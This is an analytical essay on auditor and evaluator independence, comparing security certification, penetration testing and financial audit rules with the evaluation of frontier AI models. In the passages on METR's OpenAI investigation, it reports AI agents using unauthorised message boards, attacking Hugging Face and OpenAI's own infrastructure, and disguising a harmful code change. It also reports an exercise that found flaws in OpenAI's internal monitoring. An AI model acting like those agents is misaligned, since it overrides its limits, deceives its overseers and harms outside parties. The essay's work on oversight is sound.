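1. The attacker had the device generate two weak 56-bit keys and worked out their values, which took two days in 2001.
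2. He made a new key from one half of each. The software allowed this because it didn't tie the halves of a key together.
3. The device treated the new key as a strong one, because its halves were different, and used it to encrypt the other keys for export.
4. The attacker already knew both halves, so he could decrypt everything that came out.

Finding the two weak keys takes at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 guesses, while guessing a genuine 112-bit key could take 2^112. The evaluators could have examined the hardware honestly and thoroughly without discovering this, because the weakness was outside the scope of their work. A buyer therefore needs to know which parts of a system a certificate covers.

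The incentives in card payments are particularly bad because the company that wants the certificate may not bear the losses. When money disappears from an account, a bank may accuse the customer of carelessness with the PIN or of fraud. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that cited certification in such disputes as evidence that their systems were secure, but often withheld the evaluation reports. Without the report, the customer's expert could not find out whether the evaluation had covered the weakness in question. In the earlier formula, s is small for the bank, so it has less reason to pay for a demanding test.

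### Target's assessor

Shops that accept cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Large retailers usually hire an outside assessor to check that they do. In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million credit and debit card numbers from the American retailer Target. According to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*, the security company Trustwave had told Target two months earlier that the retailer complied with the industry's standards.

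Two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave on 24 March 2014. They alleged that Target had handed its security obligations to Trustwave and that Trustwave had also monitored Target's network for intruders. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reported that the banks wanted at least $5 million for cancelling and replacing cards. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, called the suit "without merit" and denied that Trustwave had monitored the network or processed card data for Target.

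eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* notes that McCullen did not say whether Trustwave had carried out the PCI audit. The court never settled that question, because both banks withdrew within about a week. They gave no reason and kept the right to sue again.

The lawsuit is poor evidence that Trustwave was lenient. A retailer's network can change in two months, and even a retailer that meets every requirement of a standard can lose data to a clever thief. The banks withdrew the suit before they had to prove their claims, but their withdrawal doesn't show that Trustwave did its work well.

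The legal obstacle the banks faced matters more. Anita Boomstein, a payments lawyer, said in Digital Transactions' *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit* that an assessor owes a duty to its client and not to the banks that issued the cards. If she is right, an assessor can cause large losses to people who relied on its work without having to compensate them. Liability can keep an auditor honest only if somebody can enforce it, and here only the client could. The client may have been happy with an easy assessment until the theft.

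TRUSTe and BBBOnLine had used their terms to protect themselves more directly. TRUSTe prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though sites supposedly displayed them so that users would, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.

### The accusations against Delve

A newer dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Business customers often ask for one before trusting a supplier with their data. Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sells software that automates much of the preparation for these audits.

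In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of fabricating evidence and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The writer also alleged that different companies received near-identical reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* put Delve's value at $300 million and reported that several clients, including the software company Lovable, had announced they were moving to competitors.

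Delve denies the allegations. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and says that independent auditors, not Delve, review the evidence and issue the final reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it wrote in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, which had invested in it, but that doesn't settle whether the accusations are true. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes them as disputed and unresolved, and suggests that such practices are probably not the norm.

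Delve's explanation about templates is plausible, but if honest auditors produce nearly identical reports for different companies, a customer can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading the report. The lawyers advise customers to ask what the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and who did the work. They would also want to know why a set of reports showed no incidents at hundreds of companies.

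Regardless of what happened at Delve, software that brings customers to auditors can create a further conflict of interest. Suppose an audit firm has 200 clients and 160 come through one platform. No client supplies more than a small part of the firm's income, but if the platform can send its customers elsewhere, the firm depends on it for 80% of its business. By the reasoning in DeAngelo's model, the firm would then have a financial reason to resist pressure from the platform only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 80%. A rule limiting how much an auditor may earn from one client would not prevent this dependence unless it also counted referrals.

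### Who checks the certifier

BBBOnLine and the government bodies behind Common Criteria tried to protect the quality of assessments while still letting companies pay for their own. Their methods seem worth keeping, although none has had a test as rigorous as the Gujarat trial of pollution audits.

Accreditation helps if the accrediting body looks at the assessors' work. A licence that an assessor earns once and never loses will not deter much careless work. In the genuine Common Criteria process, officials who don't need the manufacturer's business read each laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. Besides accreditation for AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues want developers, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the auditors are. Such assessments would have helped a bank customer who wanted to know whether a laboratory usually missed attacks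 like the one with a paperclip.

Publishing the reports lets outsiders do some of the checking. They can't see everything, but they can see when an evaluation left out the software or when nobody will admit to having done it. Edelman proposed that regulators collect or publish complaints about certified websites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. He also thought certifiers might reasonably be held liable for negligence in their worst mistakes.

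The Ware Report, a 1970 study of computer security for the US Defense Department, recommended three kinds of certification. Design certification checks whether a product's safeguards work as intended. Installation certification checks whether an operator has set the product up safely in its own building, with its own staff and procedures. Recertification repeats some of this work periodically, because certificates go out of date. Murdoch and colleagues classify both Common Criteria and FIPS-140 as design certification, so neither could establish that a shop or a bank was using a product safely.

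Even the expiry dates on card terminals' certificates did little good, because manufacturers had usually stopped selling a model by the time its certificate expired. Murdoch and colleagues also recommend requiring a new evaluation when criminals learn a new method of attack. This makes sense because a terminal can become less secure without changing.

Someone has to make sure that certifiers carry out the re-assessments they promise. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had failed to conduct its annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, though it told the public that it re-examined its members every year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors who saw TRUSTe's seal on a site could not tell when anyone had last checked the site.

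### Break-ins supervised by a central bank

Financial regulators use private penetration testers without leaving the whole arrangement to the client. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. A bank in the scheme hires and pays two accredited firms. One studies which criminals or foreign states might attack the bank and what methods they use. The other imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, while most of its staff don't know about the test.

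The regulator takes part from the beginning, when it discusses which of the bank's services the test should cover. This makes it harder for the bank to steer the testers towards its best-defended systems. The regulator also sees the findings at the end, and the bank has to draw up a repair plan that supervisors can follow up.

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists from a national authority oversee each test and can refuse to recognise it if the bank or the testers depart from the rules. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together step by step, so the defenders learn what they should have noticed.

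Neither scheme is pass or fail. In TIBER-EU, a bank can receive confirmation that it carried out the test properly even if the testers broke into everything. This keeps D low in the earlier formula, because a serious finding does not stop the bank from getting the document it needs. The testers also have less reason to be gentle. They want the bank to hire them again, but they need to keep their accreditation too, and a regulator who has seen many tests will read their report.

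A bank may still want to hide problems because a bad result could lower its supervisor's opinion of it. It could argue for a narrow test or hire the less imaginative of two accredited firms. The regulator's involvement makes these tactics riskier, but only if its officials understand the work well enough to object.

The tests find faults such as weak passwords and staff accounts with more access than they need. The Bank of England publishes summaries of the common weaknesses without naming the banks, so other banks can check for the same problems. A private testing firm might have to keep those findings confidential. But the results for individual banks are secret, and no published trial compares supervised tests with ones that banks commission themselves, so it is unclear how many of these weaknesses an ordinary private test would also have found.

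The main benefit of any such test is the repairs that follow. OpenAI's quick repairs to ChatGPT Agent, for example, protected users whether or not anybody outside read about the flaws. But a private client can also ignore a report. The supervised schemes make that harder because someone with authority over the bank knows what the report contains and can ask six months later what the bank has done.

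Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires this kind of testing for the financial institutions that authorities select, normally at least once every three years. Some institutions may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves and is satisfied that there is no conflict of interest, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers every time.

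## Ways to change who pays the auditor and who chooses it

A bank in a supervised penetration test chooses and pays its testers, but it can't hide the results from its supervisor or decide alone what gets tested. AI developers usually have more control. They decide whether to pay an outside evaluator, which one to hire, and whether to give it access to the next model. A reform can change only one of these decisions. If a charity pays for the test, for example, the developer can still pick a friendlier evaluator next time. Even when a regulator picks the evaluator, the developer may give it access only to the public product.

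An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on a developer for access to unreleased models. This dependence is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer could turn down its next request to test an unreleased model, and the evaluator couldn't do the work its donors are paying for. In DeAngelo's model, future access would take the place of the profit from a client.

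### Conditions that evaluators set themselves

In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions on access, on pay that depends on results, and on conflicts of interest. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write their own working terms.

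Even under a rule against pay that depends on results, an evaluator can have a financial reason to write a mild report if it hopes to be rehired. Suppose a developer pays a fixed $500,000 for each year's evaluation, and the evaluator expects an 80% chance of being rehired after a mild report and a 40% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then reduces its expected fees next year by $200,000.

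Rules about when evaluators should step aside depend on what counts as a conflict of interest, and evaluators don't agree on that. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, and that the field has no shared definition of independence. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that it was "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator in such an undeveloped market. She also said she always works with the client to define a good result, because there are no clear standards to test against. This may let a client affect the conclusion by influencing the criteria, without having to influence the conclusion directly.

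A shared standard could still strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. If every competent evaluator refuses to work without certain terms, a developer can't avoid those terms by switching evaluators. But the forum's founders did not include Irregular or Accenture, and a developer that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator outside the forum. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as an initial statement, and also want standardised contracts, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

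### What METR accepts from developers

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also an outside evaluator. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

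Unlike METR, AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute that Brundage runs, accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. When AVERI launched in January 2026, The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Brundage said that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. That may well be true, but a donor can want more accountability for the industry and still prefer that their own employer be judged favorably.

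METR does accept free use of developers' models. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models in six days. That is less than 1% of the money it had just raised, so it could have paid the bill itself, but faster access would have been harder to buy. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which METR called very helpful for getting through so much data.

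### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best-documented example of what an unpaid evaluator can and can't do at a developer's invitation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR did the work. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

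OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the scope excluded both. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents attacked Hugging Face but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

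The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder summarised the access the proposal called for, which can be compared with the access METR then received.

| Access METR said a thorough investigation needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
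| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model to see whether it would do the same thing again.

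OpenAI loosened some of the limits as the work went on. The first visit was supposed to last two days, and the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained about gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they got 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, a conclusion that the first 285 transcripts alone could not have supported. Tracing random messages in this way is a good check on a sample supplied by the company under investigation.

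OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This is a sensible way to tell readers whether they are missing anything that matters, but it works only if the evaluator is willing to say when something important has been removed.

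In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR received no fee, so the pressure came from its need for access.

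METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, and they wrote well over a thousand pages. Sol was one of the models under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

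OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that another outside organization besides METR and Redwood, the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings and helped identify improvements. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement isn't an endorsement of the report.

### Whether criticism costs an evaluator its access

METR has criticised a developer and kept its access in at least one case. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and loose questions in a survey of how staff used the model, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially.

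Anthropic continued to work with METR. METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report on 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. On 22 October, they published that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

These cases show that a developer can tolerate bad news, at least when doing so publicly helps its reputation, but they don't show what evaluators left out in order to be invited back. According to a reader's comment under METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which cites a footnote on the terms of the exercise, companies could leave silently at any time, and METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. Silent exits are a particular problem because the public never learns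 that a report is missing.

### Moving the money

Several proposals would take the developer's hand off the payment, and most of them would also change who picks the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Client-pays model | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | Charities and individuals | The developer and evaluator, by agreement |
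| Pooled industry fund | The participating developers | The fund |
| Regulator's levy | All regulated developers | The regulator |
| Insurance | The insurer, which recovers it in premiums | The insurer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government |

Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed proposal for the pooled fund. In Tech Policy Press, they suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million per company, which they compare to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the criteria for assessors and pay them. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

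The contributions look large enough to fund audits. By the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a single contribution of $10 million would pay for between 17 and 33 audits at the lowest assurance level. But there may not be enough people to do them, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred full-time specialists worldwide.

Control of the fund is a bigger worry. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, provide the initial money. Together, the developers might prefer a fund that doesn't require too much of them. A company could also save money by not joining.

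A levy solves the last problem because the law makes everyone pay. The regulator collects the money and either hires the evaluators or assigns them. American accounting offers a partial precedent. Listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory fee and can't withhold it after an unfavourable inspection, although they still choose and pay their own auditors. The weakness of a levy is that it depends on the regulator being impartial. Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, even though Boeing wasn't paying them. A government that badly wants its national AI companies to succeed could pressure an evaluator just as a developer would.

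Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. An insurer would hire an evaluator before offering cover, and would charge more or refuse if the report was bad. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it has agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most $200 million and an accident does $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2% of the loss and has little reason to pay for an evaluation that would prevent the rest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks may be global and strike many policyholders at once, which makes them hard to insure. They think insurance will need the support of strong liability laws. A rich developer could also do without insurance. Insurers have a stake in this debate too, and the AI Underwriting Company is among AVERI's funders.

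The AI Security Institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo. But public funding doesn't give it a right to see models, so developers still control its access.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Random assignment directly limits auditor shopping. Suppose one of five qualified evaluators is lenient. A developer that can choose its evaluator can always pick the lenient one, but under a random draw it has only a one in five chance of getting it. The protection is weaker if the developer can reject candidates. With two vetoes, it can remove two strict evaluators and raise its chance to one in three. Legitimate objections have the same effect, because an evaluator with a conflict of interest or poor security also has to drop out.

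Specialisation also makes it harder to choose auditors by random draw. Any competent engineer can sample a chimney, but a biosecurity group can't test a model's hacking abilities. The draw has to be made within each speciality, which may have only two or three candidates. The Gujarat trial of pollution audits changed several things at once, so we can't infer from it how well a draw works alone.

A cap on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one developer limits the evaluator's dependence on that developer and still lets the developer choose its evaluator. An evaluator paid equally by six AI developers, with no other income, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds a 15% limit. To comply, it would have to earn at least 10% of its income elsewhere, or at least 40% under a 10% limit. Other income might be healthy, but needing it pushes evaluators towards consulting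 and other services, which can create their own conflicts of interest. A cap that ignores free credits and access would also miss most of METR's dependence on developers.

Rotation limits how long one evaluator stays with a developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it, citing Britain's rules for listed companies. It should make an evaluator bolder towards the end of its term, when it has no further contract to lose, provided the developer can't dismiss it early. But the evaluator leaves just as it has come to know the company well. If the developer's systems change every few months, a new evaluator might spend much of a short term working out what to ask. Having the two evaluators overlap for a year would preserve more of that knowledge.

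### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the public overseer of AI auditors to be a non-profit whose standards the government approves. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" would always look biased, so accreditors above the audit firms had to make sure everyone followed the rules. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Both firms would presumably benefit from accreditation, but the problem Brown describes is real.

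An overseer can make honest reporting more profitable for an auditor than false reporting, even if developers still choose and pay the auditor. Suppose the overseer re-checks 20% of the auditor's reports, and each re-check has a 50% chance of detecting a false report. A false report then has a 10% chance of discovery. In the simple model of an auditor with four equally profitable clients, honesty is more profitable without a penalty only if that chance exceeds 25%. With a penalty, the condition is p > q / (n × q + L), where p is the chance of discovery, q is the profit from each client, n is the number of clients and L is the penalty. A 10% chance is therefore enough if the penalty exceeds the profit from six clients.

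Accrediting auditors works only if the accreditor repeats some of their tests instead of just reading their procedures. The accreditor would also need income that doesn't come from the auditors, because depending on their fees would give it the same conflict of interest that auditors have when their clients pay them.

Fathom notes that nobody knows whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using a system would be liable if the system passed an evaluation and later caused harm. Unlimited liability might drive small evaluators out of the market before it made careless ones more careful, so Brown wants specialised insurance for auditors.

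### What the current rules fix

Most laws and pledges require some outside scrutiny and leave the developer in charge of arranging it.

| Rule or pledge | Is it binding? | Who pays | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | On companies that sign | Left open | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The developer, in the ordinary course | The developer |
| California SB 813, as introduced | No, certification was optional | Left to the market | The developer, from bodies the state designated |
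| California AB 1405, as introduced | On auditors | Left open | Left open |
| White House accord | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no fee | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | No | OpenAI offers payment; METR declines it | OpenAI |

The European code excuses a developer that looks for qualified independent evaluators and can't find any. The developer can show that it looked by, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 working days. Brundage and colleagues note that this exception could matter while there are so few evaluators. At the time of their paper, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code. The code also covers monitoring after release, for which signatories are supposed to give outside evaluators free access to their models.

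The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The act mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed draft rules that described this access in more detail, including model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. Of all these arrangements, this one comes closest to changing who pays the evaluator, who chooses it and what it can access, but the power to appoint experts offers no protection until the Commission uses it.

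Illinois made an annual audit compulsory for large developers, but the developer hires the auditor, much as a listed company does, and can replace one it dislikes. AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would therefore have had a reason to want a certificate, but not necessarily a strict one, and with several bodies to choose from they could have looked for a lenient one. The main safeguard was the attorney general's power to withdraw a designation. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. This would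 have made bad auditors easier to find without changing who hires auditors.

The White House accord is the vaguest of these documents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements are more concrete, and METR has much more access at Anthropic than any of these rules require for a private evaluator. But the companies chose their evaluators and could choose different ones next year.

Developers can also take the smaller step of giving up access to the test prompts. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and so can't train a model to pass them. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, built its AILuminate benchmark with reserve prompts for a similar reason. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to arrange a good score, though it doesn't make the evaluator independent.

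### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires audits of a simpler kind of AI, software that scores or ranks job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

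The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

Under the city's rules, an independent auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision.

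Few employers published anything. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had students examine the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, since an employer with no report might not use such software, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its software, and outsiders couldn't tell whether either was true. Fines started at no more than $500, so an employer with an embarrassing ratio might also have chosen to risk a fine rather than publish.

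The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of test calls by the comptroller's auditors to the city's hotline about these tools had gone to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Those checks mostly covered whether companies had published what the law requires. They did not include recalculating the ratios, so even the reports that employers published have had no re-checks like Gujarat's.

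## How far the lessons of security auditing apply to frontier models

Changing who pays an evaluator would achieve little if the methods of security auditing didn't work on AI models. Some of those methods clearly carry over to AI developers, which have servers, staff accounts and suppliers that penetration testers can attack in the usual way. Brundage and colleagues report that some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors. They describe conventional security auditing as mature and testing for AI-specific risks as far less developed. The harder problems come from the models themselves and from how few companies build them.

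### A handful of clients

A penetration testing firm can work for banks, shops and hospitals, so losing one client rarely threatens its survival. A firm that tests only frontier models has very few possible clients. If it has four clients that pay equally, each supplies 25% of its fees.

Accountants worry about auditors getting much smaller shares of their fees from one client. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for the profession, with stricter rules for auditors of "public interest entities", such as listed companies. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) requires an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one such client for two years in a row to consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm normally has to give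 up the client.

Britain's 2019 standard was stricter. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, fees from a listed client should not regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income. If they regularly exceeded 5%, the firm had to tell the client's board and discuss whether it needed safeguards. For most other clients the two levels were 15% and 10%, and the revised 2024 standard kept them.

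An evaluator would need seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one's share below 15%, ten to meet the 10% limit and twenty to stay out of the British warning zone. Seven would not be enough if one paid twice as much as each of the others, because its share would then be 25%.

In *Elevating ethical standards*, Penny (2024) explains that the revised British standard also adds together the fees from all companies one person controls, since that person could dismiss the auditor from all of them at once. By the same reasoning, two AI developers with the same owner would count as a single client.

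IESBA's 15% limit for public interest entities seems a better comparison for frontier AI developers than its looser 30% limit for other clients, which an evaluator with four equal clients would meet. Many frontier developers are private companies, but IESBA is stricter about public interest entities because outsiders expect more independence from their auditors, and many outsiders rely on what private AI developers say about safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may nevertheless need a higher threshold.

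IESBA also lets an auditor stay beyond five years if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because no other suitable firm is available. In frontier AI, this exception could easily apply in most cases. An auditor who stays on must have an outsider review each year's work before issuing an opinion. AI evaluators could adopt this safeguard now by asking another evaluator to check their report on a developer they depend on, if the developer lets them share the evidence.

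### Evaluators that also sell training data

An evaluator can earn other income by selling different services, but the most likely buyers are often the developers it tests. Some companies that test AI models with private questions also sell training data, as Scale AI has done. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If a company earns $1 million from testing a developer's model and $20 million from selling that developer data, a harsh report puts $21 million at risk.

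The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) also warns that an auditor's independence may suffer when a large share of a client's fees is for services other than the audit. It suggests reducing those services, or having the audit reviewed by someone who worked on neither the audit nor the other services.

A company that sells training data may also favour a client by accident. Its experts might write thousands of example answers for one developer to train on, and later judge the answers of several developers' models. The first developer's model will have learned to write the way these experts like, so it may win even if no test question has leaked and every judge is trying to be fair. Hiding the models' names wouldn't help, because the judges would still prefer that style. The company could use judges who have written no training data, and it could publish its data contracts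 so that readers know which results to treat with caution.

### What counts as passing

A penetration tester can work without a pass mark, since a route into the customer database is a fault regardless of any standard, and the client can close it. Certification requires a pass mark because customers want to know that the product is good enough.

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for an audit. Evaluators make different assumptions about who might misuse a model and how, score the results differently, and often don't make clear what would count as a failure. Many of developers' own claims are too vague to verify. An evaluator can report that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether that is acceptable.

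Agreeing on a rule quickly would create other difficulties. Standards bodies usually revise their rules over years, while AI models' abilities change within months. Developers may also learn to meet a fixed measure without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit general and let the methods change. That seems sensible, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement, and they acknowledge that flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

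Evaluators got more practical advice in 2026. OpenAI published its playbook in May. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In it, the network asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and then to explain why the test measures it.

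The network's guidance covers existing tests that software can score, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how models tend to behave without instructions. OpenAI's document covers agents and safeguards, but OpenAI says that evaluators need more research on how to test for misalignment. Neither document explains how to establish whether a model would covertly work against its developer, and neither sets a pass mark for any test.

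### Getting the same answer twice

A penetration tester who finds a way into a server can usually show it to the client again the next day. A problem with an AI model may be harder to reproduce, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the International Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. It recommends asking each question several times and reporting the uncertainty.

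Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request 2% of the time. A tester who tries ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing it, while one who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance. If a hundred attempts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce 30,000 dangerous answers.

The scoring rule can affect an agent's score as much as chance does. Suppose an agent breaks into a simulated network in 10% of its attempts. It scores 10% if the evaluator reports the average, but about 65% if the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts any success, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. The second figure is more relevant to a criminal who can keep trying. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $500 on average, which is easier to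 compare with an attacker's budget.

The model may also change during the test. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that update a model halfway through an evaluation, introduce new settings without warning, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded. The International Network advises evaluators to run a few questions first and compare the results with published scores, which can reveal a faulty connection or a degraded model. But if the only published scores are the developer's, this check relies on the same claims the evaluator is supposed to test. Asking the same questions at the start and end of the evaluation would give the evaluator some independent evidence of any change.

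Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to specify the model version, the safeguards and the way customers use the model, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. Some findings would last longer than others. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour.

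Even if the model stays the same, its measured ability depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools and memory. On long tasks, some harnesses use "compaction", which keeps the important details of earlier work as the record grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its simulated networks with compaction, so an evaluator without it would have reported weaker hacking ability. OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each kind of claim.

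| Claim | Recommended set-up | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The best tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | A low score may come from poor tools or too small a budget |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with harnesses chosen in advance | The shared set-up may suit one model better |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | Resistance to simple requests says little about experts |

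OpenAI wants evaluators to call a model's score a lower bound if it is still rising when the money runs out. Security testers have a similar difficulty, because a successful break-in proves that the defences are too weak for that kind of attacker, but a failed one doesn't prove that a better-funded attacker would fail too.

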